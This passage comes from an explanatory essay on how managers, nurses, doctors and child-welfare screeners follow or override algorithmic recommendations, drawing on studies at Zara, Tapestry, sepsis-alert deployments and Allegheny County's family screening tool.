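Workload affected the two kinds of manager differently. One extra category in a group raised the chance of an override by 6.8% for Zara's own stores but lowered it by 2.8% for franchises, though the evidence for the franchise figure is weaker. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca suggest, without direct evidence, that managers at headquarters may have felt they had to prove themselves to their colleagues, while franchise managers could leave a hard problem to the tool without anybody comparing them. When managers of either kind overrode the tool, they tended to cut prices more deeply than it recommended and to leave one fewer category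 in the group, as the old rule would lead them to do.

The old rule seems to explain only part of the overriding. The estimate implies that if one category's stock will last ten weeks longer than another's, its recommended price is only about nine percentage points more likely to be overridden. In Zara's own stores, more than two in five overrides set a price above the recommendation. A desire to clear stock can't explain those, though some may have come from merging categories.

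Managers' private information could also explain some of the pattern. A coat may sell slowly because customers dislike the colour, and a manager who has heard this from the shops has a good reason to cut the price early. The regression doesn't measure what managers knew. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca accept that records like these can be consistent with a particular bias but can't prove it.

According to the Zara study, managers had no financial reason to reject the tool, because their bonuses rewarded the same goal it was built to meet. This is more convincing for Zara's employees than for franchise companies, which are separate businesses and might want to clear stock to free up cash or storage space, like the independent store owners who turned down car parts. But the response to Zara's screen change is some evidence against the idea that franchises rejected the tool because they needed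 cash or space, since a company that badly needed space would still need it after seeing a new revenue figure.

### A revenue figure, then something to compare it with

Zara had modelled the tool's screen on the old weekly reports, so stock levels and rotation were still the most prominent figures. For the summer 2011 sale, it added a measure of revenue called Y:

Y = 100 × clearance revenue so far ÷ value of the starting stock at regular prices.

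A group that began the sale with €100,000 of stock and has earned €42,000 in revenue has a Y of 42. The starting stock is fixed, so a manager who maximises Y also maximises revenue.

The new figure had no significant effect on franchise managers. Their adherence changed by one to two percentage points relative to that of managers at Zara's own stores, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

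For the summer 2012 sale, Zara also showed managers their own Y for the same group in the same week of the previous year, as a reference point. A manager who might not know whether a Y of 42 is good or bad can tell from last year's 47 that the group is behind. Franchise adherence then rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to Zara's own stores, from a 2010 baseline of 46.4%.

The franchise managers who had followed the tool least changed the most. Adherence rose by 15.3 points in the lowest quarter of managers and 5.5 in the next, stayed the same in the third, and fell by 4.7 points in the highest. Some of this is probably regression to the mean, since managers with unusually low or high adherence in one period tend to move back towards the average in the next, even if the software stays the same. The overall rise is harder to explain this way, because average franchise adherence had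 not changed when Zara added Y alone.

Zara changed every country's screen at once, so the study had no comparison group that kept the old screen. Managers of Zara's own stores had given feedback on the screen and helped improve it. According to UCLA Anderson Review, they were already taking Y into account before the screen showed it, and their adherence increased slightly. If the reference point caused that increase, the 9.5 points understate its effect on franchises. But if anything else changed for franchises in 2012, the estimate wrongly includes the effect of that change.

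Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca considered whether the new figures had merely reminded franchise managers that the tool existed. They rejected this explanation because a reminder should also have worked the first time. That is a fair argument, but it doesn't rule out a delayed effect. Franchise managers had used Y through two sales before they saw last year's figure beside it, and the comparison might have had less effect on managers who were new to Y.

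It is a little surprising that managers needed either figure. The tool already forecast the revenue from its recommended price, and it recalculated the forecast when a manager entered a different one. Managers could see when their override lowered the forecast revenue, and many went ahead anyway. They may not have believed the forecast. Last year's revenue is harder to dismiss because it is a record of actual sales.

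Last year's revenue is still a rough guide. A group can fall behind because the winter was warm, and a manager who did badly last year can easily look good this year. Managers also can't tell from the comparison whether they would earn more by following the tool. IESE's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* (2023), a summary from the business school where Sáez de Tejada Cuenca works, suggests comparing decisions made the new way with those made the old way. Zara could do this by having a manager follow the tool for a random half of the product groups and showing the Y for each half at the end of the sale.

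Between the winter sales of 2010 and 2013, adherence rose and became more similar across countries, and Y improved overall. Other things may also have changed over those three years, so the 2008 pilot is better evidence that following the tool raises revenue. Average adherence was still below 70% after both changes. But Zara made these gains without restricting anyone's right to override the tool, whereas some planners at Amazon wanted hard enforcement. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca advise against forcing managers to follow the tool or monitoring them to make sure they do, because Zara had deliberately chosen to let them depart from it.

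### Two algorithms at Tapestry

Allocators at Tapestry decide how many of each product to send to each store. If they send a store too few handbags, it runs out and loses sales. If they send too many, the bags sit on a shelf while another store runs out.

DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) report the experiment at Tapestry in *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making*. Brown explains its design in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, an article from the MIT Sloan School of Management. For half of the decisions, allocators received recommendations from a simple algorithm that took a weighted average of the last three weeks' sales. For the other half, the recommendations came from a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of sales along with information such as promotions and holidays.

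Anybody can check the simple algorithm by hand. Suppose it gives the latest week a weight of 50%, the week before 30% and the week before that 20%. If a store sold ten bags last week, four the week before and six before that, the forecast is

0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 6 = 7.4 bags.

The machine-learning model finds patterns in far more data, and an allocator has no comparable sum to check.

DeStefano and colleagues found that when allocators felt very uncertain about demand, they accepted more of the machine-learning model's recommendations than of the simple algorithm's. This contradicts the common assumption that people trust an algorithm more if they can see how it works. The allocators' decisions also turned out better with the machine-learning model, with stores running out of stock less often, selling more items and earning more revenue.

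### Why allocators second-guessed the one they understood

The researchers then held 31 interviews with 14 employees, ten of whom made allocation decisions. Both algorithms had made recommendations that conflicted with allocators' first judgement, but allocators responded differently to each. With the simple algorithm, they looked for the reason behind the recommendation, made up a story to explain it, and often concluded that the recommendation was wrong. DeStefano and colleagues call this "overconfident troubleshooting", because the allocators believed they understood the causes better than they did.

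Suppose an allocator plans to send four bags, then sees a recommendation of seven. The allocator can see from the sum that last week's ten sales raised the figure, decides that a tour group must have come through the shop, discounts that week and sends five. There may have been a tour group, but the allocator inferred it from the arithmetic. With the machine-learning model, the allocator can't pick out a single week to discount, and so has less basis for such an explanation.

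Allocators also knew that their peers had helped to develop and test the machine-learning model, which reassured them when they were unsure. DeStefano and colleagues call this "social proofing". They attribute allocators' higher acceptance to the combination of peer involvement and a model whose workings they couldn't examine.

The two algorithms differed in how easy they were to understand, in the data they used and in who had helped to build them, so the experiment can't show how much each difference contributed. The interviews help, but people don't always know why they trusted something, and ten allocators at one company are a small group.

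Allocators may also have had a good reason to prefer the machine-learning model. The simple model's average of the last three weeks is a poor guide to the week before Christmas, and somebody who knows this should adjust it. DeStefano and colleagues reply that the two models performed similarly, so the worse results with the simple one must come from the allocators' changes. That argument depends on the models also being similar around holidays and promotions, which the machine-learning model took into account. If it was better in those weeks, some of the extra revenue came from the model rather than from allocators' willingness to follow it.

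Peer involvement can improve a tool as well as its reputation, and an employer should care whether it does both. An allocator who tests a model may notice that it sends winter boots to Miami, and the developers can then fix the error. Colleagues who hear about this have a sound reason to trust the model more. If the developers only invite a respected allocator to a few meetings, colleagues may trust the model just as much without good reason. A company could guard against this by publishing what the testers found and what the developers changed in response.

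The allocators' trust led to good results because the model was good. The experiment did not test how they would have responded to a bad recommendation, such as one based on a store's sales being entered twice. People who accept recommendations they can't question may fall into automation bias, and the acceptance rate in Tapestry's records would be high whether or not this had happened.

### Feedback on results and explanations of the model

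Much of the apparent conflict between the Zara and Tapestry findings comes from different uses of the word "interpretable". Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca use it for the revenue figure, which Zara's managers could make sense of once they saw it next to last year's. The managers got feedback on their own results but learned nothing new about how the tool forecast demand or chose a price. DeStefano and colleagues use the word for the algorithm itself. Tapestry's simple algorithm let allocators see how the software had reached its number.

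Showing managers how their revenue compares with last year's and showing allocators how a forecast was calculated can plausibly have opposite effects on adherence to the system's recommendations. A manager whose revenue is behind last year's has a reason to doubt their own pricing. An allocator who can see the calculation has something specific to dispute, and may never have to examine their own first guess.

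On this reading, the evidence from Zara doesn't support IESE's advice that tools should explain the logic behind their recommendations, especially when those differ from an old rule of thumb. Zara's successful change didn't include such explanations, and Tapestry's experience suggests that they could backfire.

Other research also gives little reason to expect explanations to raise adherence. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Is It So Hard for AI to Win User Trust* describes experiments with paid participants in which making the AI interpretable had no significant effect on trust. The ward managers who saw reasons for suggested shift changes accepted hardly any more of them. The Wharton experiments also found that people could stop trusting an AI after a single failure, much as in the original work on algorithm aversion, so the kind of feedback an employer chooses matters. Zara showed managers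 their own revenue, but a screen listing the tool's worst forecasts might have reduced adherence, even if the managers' own forecasts were worse.

But higher adherence is useful only if it improves decisions, and explanations may help people choose better overrides. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) reports a hiring experiment in which participants had private information. Some received recommendations from an ordinary predictive algorithm, and others from algorithms designed to complement what people knew. The researchers also tested whether participants understood how the recommendations worked.

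With the predictive algorithm, the 585 people who answered every question correctly did no better than the 376 who got at least one wrong. With the complementary algorithms, only those who had answered everything correctly improved further. To use these algorithms well, participants had to recognize when their private information meant a recommendation was wrong, which required knowing what the recommendation was based on. The study did not randomize who understood the algorithm, so those who did may simply have been more attentive. The equal results with the predictive algorithm make that less likely, since attentive people would probably have done better with it too.

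An employer might therefore do better to tell staff what a tool leaves out than to show them how it calculates. Experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues support this, because people relied on an algorithm more sensibly after learning which inputs it used. At Tapestry, a note beside the simple forecast could have read "does not include next week's promotion". An allocator would then know to send more bags that week, and would have less reason in other weeks to imagine causes the forecast had missed, such as a tour group.

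The distinction between feedback and explanation fits both companies, but neither tested it. Zara added feedback without explaining the model. Tapestry did not vary feedback, and it compared two different models rather than one model with and without an explanation. The tasks also differed, since Zara's managers set prices once a week for a whole country and Tapestry's allocators sent stock to individual stores. With two cases and this many differences, other explanations would fit equally well, such as the influence of colleagues, which was present at Zara's headquarters and in the testing of Tapestry's model. Evidence from real workplaces is still fairly scarce. Of the 39 papers in *Management Science*'s special issue on people and algorithms, eight used field experiments, according to its *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*.

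A retailer could test the distinction by giving all its allocators the same model and dividing them at random into four groups. One group would see only the recommendations. The other three would also see their own past results, an explanation of the model, or both. The retailer should randomize by person rather than by product, because an allocator who learns how the model treats handbags will remember it when allocating shoes. It should measure sales and stockouts as well as adherence. If explanations lowered adherence but reduced stockouts, the allocators would be using them to find the model's mistakes, and the retailer should keep the explanations.

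## Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to infection damages its own organs. In the United States, it leads to about 1.7 million adult hospital stays a year (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*) and more than 350,000 deaths (STAT, *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory*). Antibiotics and fluids can stop it, but early signs such as fever and a fast pulse also fit many milder illnesses. Each hour of delay in treatment is associated with a 4% rise in mortality, so hospitals use software to try to detect sepsis before staff recognise it.

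The simplest software applies a fixed rule. Northern Light Health's *Possible Adult Sepsis Alerts* (2025), a set of instructions for ward nurses, describes an alert that appears when the record shows at least two signs of inflammation and one sign of a failing organ. The nurse sees an icon on the screen, contacts the clinician in charge for directions, and records the contact. A prediction model instead calculates a risk score from vital signs, laboratory results and other data, and updates it throughout the stay. The hospital picks a threshold, and any score above it triggers an alert. A lower threshold catches more cases but also raises more false alarms.

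Clinicians still decide whether to examine the patient, order tests or start treatment. They can't treat everyone the software flags, because antibiotics have side effects and overuse breeds resistant bacteria. The most common override is therefore to do nothing, often without recording a reason. Unlike a ward manager who edits a draft roster, a nurse who ignores an alert may never have looked at it.

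### One right alert in eight

Epic, a company that sells electronic record systems to hospitals, released the best-known sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 stays at their own hospital, 6.6% of which involved sepsis, and published the results in 2021. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* quotes their main findings, that the model triggered an alert for 33% of patients with sepsis (its sensitivity) and no alert for 83% of patients without it (its specificity).

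In 1,000 such stays, 66 patients have sepsis. The model flags 33% of them, or 22, and misses 44. It also flags 17% of the 934 patients without sepsis, which makes 159 false alarms. The share of alerts that are right is therefore

22 ÷ (22 + 159) = 12%.

The share of correct alerts is low partly because few patients have sepsis. If the model had caught all 66 patients with sepsis and kept its specificity of 83%, only 29% of its alerts would have been right. On a ward where 2% of patients had sepsis, a model with the sensitivity and specificity found at Michigan would be right in 4% of its alerts.

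According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the researchers and Epic defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently. Epic used billing codes, which the researchers considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The researchers did not accuse Epic of miscalculating.

### Why a nurse might ignore the alert

Even a correct alert is of little use if the patient is already getting treatment. In the whole Michigan study, the model flagged only 183 septic patients who had not received antibiotics in time. For every 1,000 stays, about five of the 181 alerts were for such patients.

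One reason is that the model had partly learned to detect doctors' own suspicions. It used antibiotic orders as an input, and a doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the model identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases, but in only 53% when it could use nothing recorded after a doctor ordered a blood culture. (These percentages use a different measure from the 33% above.)

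Suppose a nurse needs ten minutes to check each alert. Checking all 181 alerts would take about 30 hours, or six hours for each of the five patients. If one septic patient in ten dies in hospital, and the alert brings treatment forward by three hours, the risk of death would fall from 10% to about 8.9%, based on the 4% figure. The hospital would prevent one death for every 90 such patients, which would require about 540 hours of checking. This estimate favors the alert because it assumes that delay itself causes the extra deaths and that doctors act every time a nurse calls.

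Many hospitals would pay for 540 hours of a nurse's time to save a life. But checking an alert takes a ward nurse away for ten minutes from patients who certainly need care, and has less than a one in 30 chance of revealing late treatment. A nurse can therefore reasonably ignore an alert, even though the hospital as a whole would benefit from somebody checking it.

### How false alarms weaken the true ones

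True and false alerts look the same on the screen, so staff who learn that most are false tend to respond less to all of them. This is called alert fatigue. If staff respond to true and false alerts at the same rate, the share of septic patients who get a response because of an alert is

sensitivity × response rate.

*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. At that rate, and with a sensitivity of 33%, staff would respond to alerts for about 4% of septic patients, or three of the 66. The actual figure could be higher, because a nurse may go to the bedside without acknowledging the alert on screen, and experienced staff may recognise some of the true alerts.

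Raising the alert threshold can therefore get more septic patients a response, even though the model detects fewer of them, if staff answer a larger share of alerts. If a higher threshold cut sensitivity to 20% but staff then answered 60% of alerts, 12% of septic patients would get a response. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes a hospital where an earlier alert had produced so many false positives that clinicians disengaged. For its replacement, the team chose a threshold meant to avoid alert fatigue and accepted a sensitivity of 76%, below its target of 80%.

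Trusting alerts too much is also risky. At Michigan, 44 of the 66 septic patients would have triggered no alert, and a nurse prone to automation bias might take the lack of one as a sign that the patient was safe.

### The Epic model since 2021

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report these numbers in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They tested the new version on 227,091 patient visits and stays at four US health systems.

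For each system, the researchers set the threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. The table shows their results as counts per 1,000 patients and includes the original Michigan study.

| Health system and version | Septic patients | Caught | False alarms | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, version 1 | 66 | 22 | 159 | 12% |
| Michigan, version 2 | 41 | 25 | 163 | 13% |
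| Oregon Health & Science University, version 2 | 64 | 38 | 109 | 26% |
| Emory, version 2 | 35 | 21 | 63 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, version 2 | 18 | 11 | 43 | 20% |

The Michigan rows aren't strictly comparable, because the two studies defined sepsis differently and the later one left out some patients for whom the model had no reliable score. Still, a Michigan nurse would hardly notice from the false alarms that version 2 is better, though it catches a much larger share of septic patients. In a direct comparison at the same 60% sensitivity, version 2 beat version 1 at all four systems. Between 7% and 14% of version 1's alerts were right.

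The new version also seems to depend less on doctors' suspicions. In the cases it caught, its warning came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before a clinician first ordered antibiotics, a body fluid culture or a lactate test. However, the alerts were live during the study, and the researchers counted a patient as septic only if a clinician had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert could therefore look correct partly because it had prompted those orders. Wong and colleagues think this effect was small, because recorded sepsis rates did not change after the new version was introduced.

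The number of alerts staff receive also depends on which type of alert the hospital chooses. A model that recalculates its score every 15 minutes can flag the same patient repeatedly. If an alert counts as correct only when sepsis follows within 12 hours, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis. Silencing repeats for eight hours reduces interruptions but doesn't make any single alert more likely to be correct.

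### The nurses who relayed Duke's alerts

An earlier warning system at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina had caused alarm fatigue without improving patients' outcomes. When the hospital introduced a new model, Sepsis Watch, in November 2018, it therefore sent the alerts to its rapid response nurses, who help with deteriorating patients throughout the hospital, rather than to emergency department staff. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes how the team designed the work and the software together.

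The model updates each emergency patient's risk every hour, and a separate program checks every five minutes for patients who already meet the criteria for sepsis. A rapid response nurse sees the patients as coloured cards on a tablet, black for those who meet the criteria and red for those at high risk. The nurse reads the chart of each patient with a black or red card and phones the emergency doctor. A patient goes on the treatment list only after the doctor agrees that the patient probably has sepsis. The nurse then tracks whether staff complete the recommended tests and treatments by the three-hour and six-hour deadlines.

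The workload was manageable. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* gives a daily average of 14 patients who met the criteria and seven at high risk, which comes to slightly less than one call an hour.

The figures don't show how difficult the calls were. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with eight of the nurses and seven emergency doctors, held between January and April 2019. At first, some doctors asked who the nurses were, and worried that they might be sued for malpractice if they declined to treat a patient who then developed sepsis. One nurse said that doctors would not like being told to start antibiotics by a nurse who did not work with them and was not in the department. A doctor in the middle of a resuscitation might not come to the phone for an hour or two.

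The nurses found ways to make their calls to doctors more welcome. One would give her name, mention the patient's cough and the antibiotics already ordered, and then ask, "Are you thinking sepsis?" The details showed that she had read the chart, and the question left the diagnosis to the doctor. When nurses weren't sure about a patient, they also waited for more information to appear in the record before calling. That could make the call more useful, but it used up some of the time the early warning had gained.

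Elish and Watkins, in *Repairing Innovation* (2020), call this "repair work". The new system disrupted the usual relations between doctors and nurses, and the nurses had to restore them before it could function. They dealt with professional hierarchy and managed doctors' feelings as well as their own, work that Elish and Watkins say hospitals often overlook and undervalue. The nurses also had to answer for a model that nobody on the phone could explain. When doctors asked why the AI had flagged a patient, "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm," Dina Sarro, who helped lead the nurses, told WIRED in *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*.

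Besides their concerns about status, the doctors had practical objections. One told Sandhu and colleagues that ordering blood cultures always brought a call from Sepsis Watch an hour later. Duke's designers had included such orders among the model's inputs because they made its predictions more accurate, but the calls interrupted doctors who had already thought of infection and gave them no new information. Another doctor had sent at least two patients to intensive care without getting a call about them. Several thought the system would be more useful to junior doctors, or in hospitals that see less sepsis.

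Nurses trusted the model more than doctors did. The nurses used it every day, and the project team showed them data on its successes. Several doctors asked for similar feedback, including cases they had missed and Sepsis Watch had flagged. Giving doctors this feedback would be an easy improvement, provided they also saw the cases that the model missed and they caught.

This is good evidence about how to get staff to use an alert, but not about whether patients benefited. The researchers, who worked at Duke, interviewed 15 volunteers, four of whom had helped to develop the programme. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* credits Sepsis Watch with better compliance with treatment guidelines, but the rates it quotes, such as 62% of patients receiving antibiotics within three hours, are from before the launch.

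### TREWS and the doctors who answered quickly

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins, alerts the treating clinician directly rather than through a nurse. The alert appears in the patient's record, where the clinician can open the analysis and enter whether the patient has sepsis. Before launching it at a new hospital, the team met clinicians there, recruited supporters among them and ran the alert silently to check how often it would fire.

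At five hospitals between April 2018 and March 2020, clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of patients with an alert, and for 73% within three hours. Both rates are much higher than the 13% for Epic's model, but they don't measure adherence, because an evaluation can reject the alert. Clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the patients they evaluated. Among evaluated patients whom researchers later classified as septic, clinicians confirmed sepsis in 71% and overrode or failed to confirm a correct alert in the other 29%.

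The recorded answers show that clinicians were more likely to dismiss a correct alert during evening and night shifts, or when the patient lacked typical symptoms or was severely ill overall. They were less likely to do so if they had dealt with an alert recently. They were also less likely to evaluate an alert after a day with many others, which is consistent with alert fatigue. A hospital that logs only whether staff opened the alert could not detect most of these patterns.

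Adams and colleagues (2022) then examined deaths. Of the 590,736 patients the system had monitored, the main analysis covered 6,877 with sepsis whom it had flagged. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports that adjusted mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower, a relative reduction of 18.7%, when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours.

Nobody assigned clinicians to respond quickly or slowly, so we can't conclude that the alert saved those lives. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* gives the example of a small or overwhelmed team, which might respond late and also give worse care.

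Suppose the alert has no effect. Of 1,000 septic patients, 500 arrive on quiet shifts, and 12% of them die. The other 500 arrive on busy shifts, and 20% of them die. Clinicians promptly confirm 80% of alerts on quiet shifts and 40% on busy ones.

| | Quiet shifts | Busy shifts | Deaths | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt confirmation | 400 patients | 200 patients | 88 of 600 | 14.7% |
| Late or no confirmation | 100 patients | 300 patients | 72 of 400 | 18.0% |

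The gap is 3.3 points, the same as in the study, although the alert had no effect. Adams and colleagues adjusted for many differences between patients, which should remove part of this bias, but they could adjust only for what the hospitals had recorded. The comparison could also understate the benefit of a prompt response if clinicians respond fastest to the sickest patients.

Even if prompt confirmation saves lives, a doctor who confirms an alert within an hour might have recognised the sepsis just as quickly without it. The study compared different responses to an alert and did not compare patients with and without one. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* therefore overstates the evidence when it says that TREWS was shown to reduce mortality in a trial. Its suggestion that clinicians' early involvement in the design helped adoption is better supported, although TREWS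 also differed from Epic's model in its training data and in the support it received from its hospitals.

### What randomized trials add

*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) reviews nine studies in which clinicians received an AI system's output while treating patients. The search ran to May 2026, and six of the studies were randomized trials. Care consistently became faster or more thorough, but the evidence for fewer deaths was weak. Four studies reported lower mortality, and three of those were not randomized.

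A trial by Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) is the most useful comparison with TREWS because it randomly assigned which patients' alerts staff would see. It covered 598 septic patients in one emergency department. In the alert group, the system displayed a warning in the patient's record and notified a pharmacist. These patients received antibiotics after 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours under standard care, and spent 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a trial in Thailand that also found faster treatment, with 68% of patients in the alert group receiving antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60% in the other group.

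The largest study of dedicated staff, by Escobar and colleagues (2020), was not randomized. It examined a system for deteriorating patients, not only those with sepsis, at 19 US hospitals. Nurses working remotely reviewed the system's hourly scores, much as Duke's nurses did. Among 43,949 hospital stays that triggered an alert, mortality within 30 days was 16% lower than in hospitals that had not yet introduced the system. Comparing hospitals with and without the system avoids the problem of comparing prompt responders with late ones, but hospitals that adopted it earlier may have differed in other ways.

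Simple before-and-after comparisons are even less reliable, because hospital care changes over time. *Digital innovation in healthcare* (2025) analysed records of 718,000 patients in the English health service. The odds of death fell by 5% to 12% after hospital groups introduced sepsis screening tools. Once the researchers allowed for existing trends, the fall was significant in only two of the three groups that had introduced a tool.

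Taj and colleagues conclude that the benefit seems to depend as much on who receives an alert and acts on it as on how well the model predicts. The successful systems support this, since pharmacists or remote nurses did some of the checking that ward staff have little time for. But each study tested the model and the staffing together. A hospital could separate their effects by running one model everywhere and randomly assigning wards to send its alerts either to the bedside nurse or to a dedicated one. It would need to weigh any benefit against the dedicated nurses' hours and the time doctors spend answering their calls.

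## The child-welfare risk score in Allegheny County

Child protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, use software called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. They need a supervisor's approval to override its strongest warnings, whereas a nurse can override a sepsis alert by doing nothing. Early on, a technical fault gave staff some wrong scores, which let researchers check whether staff followed the tool when it was wrong.

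### What the score predicts and who sees it

When somebody reports a concern about a child, a call screener recommends whether the county should investigate. State law requires an investigation of some reports, mainly those that allege abuse. Staff decide whether to investigate the rest, most of which allege neglect. Before the county introduced the risk score, screeners could look up a family's records but couldn't efficiently read and interpret them all. They sent almost half of the lowest-risk cases for investigation and dismissed one in four of the highest-risk ones, according to a research review by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024).

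The county introduced the tool in August 2016. It estimates the probability that a court will remove a child from home within two years. Its developers built the first version from nearly 77,000 reports made between 2010 and 2014, with 800 pieces of information available for each. The inputs include earlier reports about the family and its contact with courts, jails and behavioural health services, but not race. A removal is a court's decision, so the score measures harm to the child only indirectly.

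The score runs from 1 to 20, and the screener sees the highest score of any child in the report. The first version also predicted whether somebody would report the child again, and showed the higher of the two scores. The county later dropped that prediction because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect.

In the first version, a removal score of 18 or more triggered a "mandatory screen-in" flag, but staff could still dismiss the report if a supervisor approved. By 2024, a score of 18 or more with a child under 16 in the household produced a "high-risk protocol" notice instead of a number, and the software selected an investigation by default. When the notice is low-risk, the software selects dismissal by default, but *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) reports that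 screeners can investigate those families without a supervisor's approval. The investigators who visit families never see the score.

### How screeners responded to wrong scores

The fault was in the software's live database queries, some of which returned zero for information the county had. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores from the correct records and compared them with the scores screeners had seen. Their data covered 11,802 reports between August 2016 and December 2017. Most of the displayed scores were correct or nearly so.

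Suppose two families both have a score of 13 on the screen. The first family's score is correct. The second should have scored 18, but the software counted its earlier reports as zero. If screeners relied only on the score, they would investigate both kinds of family equally often.

Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, screeners chose to investigate almost 60% of those whose score was too low and around 30% of the others. Investigators then accepted for services more than half of the underestimated families they visited, compared with 15% of the others. Because investigators didn't know the scores, this is good evidence that screeners had picked out families who needed attention.

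Screeners took some account of the tool. Before the launch, they investigated 58% of the cases that would have qualified for a mandatory flag. Afterwards they investigated 71% of such cases, while the overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%.

The evidence is weaker for scores that were too high. Staff dismissed 34% of all cases with a mandatory flag, and 43% of those flagged in error. This suggests they could sometimes recognise a false warning, but they still investigated most of the wrongly flagged families. Outside the highest band of scores, they showed no clear tendency to correct overestimates.

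### What the fault can and cannot establish

These results show that people can protect a system from bad data if they have another way to see the facts. Screeners had the report itself and could still open the family's correct records, so the fault left them with county information that the score did not reflect.

However, the fault did not affect families at random. A query that wrongly returns zero changes a family's data only if there was something to count, so underestimated families probably had longer records than others with the same displayed score. In a follow-up with the same title, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) compared families with the same *correct* score and found that the odds of an investigation were 70% higher when the displayed score was too low than when it was right. A score that is too low can't plausibly make a family look more worrying, so the underestimated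 families must have differed in ways that even the correct score missed.

The comparison also treats the recalculated score as correct, although it is only what the model would have predicted with the right data. Screeners who noticed that a history of earlier reports was missing might not notice if the model gave such a history too much weight. They may not have noticed any errors, since a screener who read the records first and gave the score little weight would produce much the same pattern as one who saw a strange score and corrected it.

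No one can check the dismissed cases in the same way, because no investigator visited those families. Amazon faces the same problem when managers reject its staffing recommendations.

The screeners in the study had also learned to make these decisions without a score. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that less experienced workers followed the scores more closely than senior workers who had done the job before the tool was introduced. The less experienced workers may have been right to do so, but a county that relies on screeners to catch faults needs to teach new staff to read the records without the score.

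### Automation bias and the supervisor's approval

Automation bias can lead a screener to dismiss a child in danger because the software gave no warning (an error of omission), or to send investigators to a family because of a warning that the available evidence contradicts (an error of commission). Screeners in Allegheny County largely avoided errors of omission while the fault lasted, but the follow-up found signs of errors of commission in cases with a mandatory flag.

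The odds of an investigation were about 2.4 times as high for families with an erroneous flag as for families with the same correct score and no flag. If staff would otherwise have investigated half of these families, the flag would raise the share to about 71%. Investigations of wrongly flagged families also appeared less likely to lead to services or a reopened case. There were only 41 such reports, and neither result met the study's strict standard for statistical significance, so these results are only a warning sign.

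This is consistent with the earlier result that staff dismissed wrongly flagged families more often than other flagged families. Staff may have recognised some of the wrong flags and still investigated more of these families than they would have without the flag.

The approval rule could explain this, because a screener has to persuade a supervisor to dismiss a flagged case but not to investigate it. Among families who should have had a flag, staff investigated about the same share whether or not it appeared. If both patterns are real, the rule had its largest effect on cases where the flag appeared in error. But most of the families whose flag was missing still had fairly high scores on the screen, so screeners had some warning.

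### What screeners said the score left out

Kawakami and colleagues (2022) observed and interviewed the county's call screeners. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' summary of the study, screeners used the details of an allegation to work out what was happening in a family and why, and then decided whether to rely on the score.

Suppose a teacher reports that a boy has come to school without a coat for a week, and the family's score is 18, largely because of the father's criminal record. The score is the same whether the teacher adds that the father moved out two years ago or that he moved back last week, but the first gives the screener a reason to discount the score and the second makes the criminal record more worrying.

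Such explanations can also be wrong, as they apparently were when Tapestry's allocators made up reasons for a sales figure. The county's screeners did not know which data the tool used or how much weight it gave them, and some reran it with slightly different data to find out. Without that knowledge, they could easily count a detail twice, as supply chain planners did with the weather.

Some screeners also felt pressure to follow the score or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing with it. They thought the county gave little weight to their feedback. The county included these complaints in its own review, even though it is an interested party. The same review concludes that staff use the tool prudently.

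Evidence from Douglas County, Colorado, suggests that staff can also cite missing context to dismiss any score they dislike. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of meetings about 207 reports, some of which came with a score from a similar tool. Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores. When a score differed from their own view, they tended to say that it overemphasised the family's history or lacked context. The researchers found only two instances in which a high score changed a decision.

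### The dispute over racial disparities

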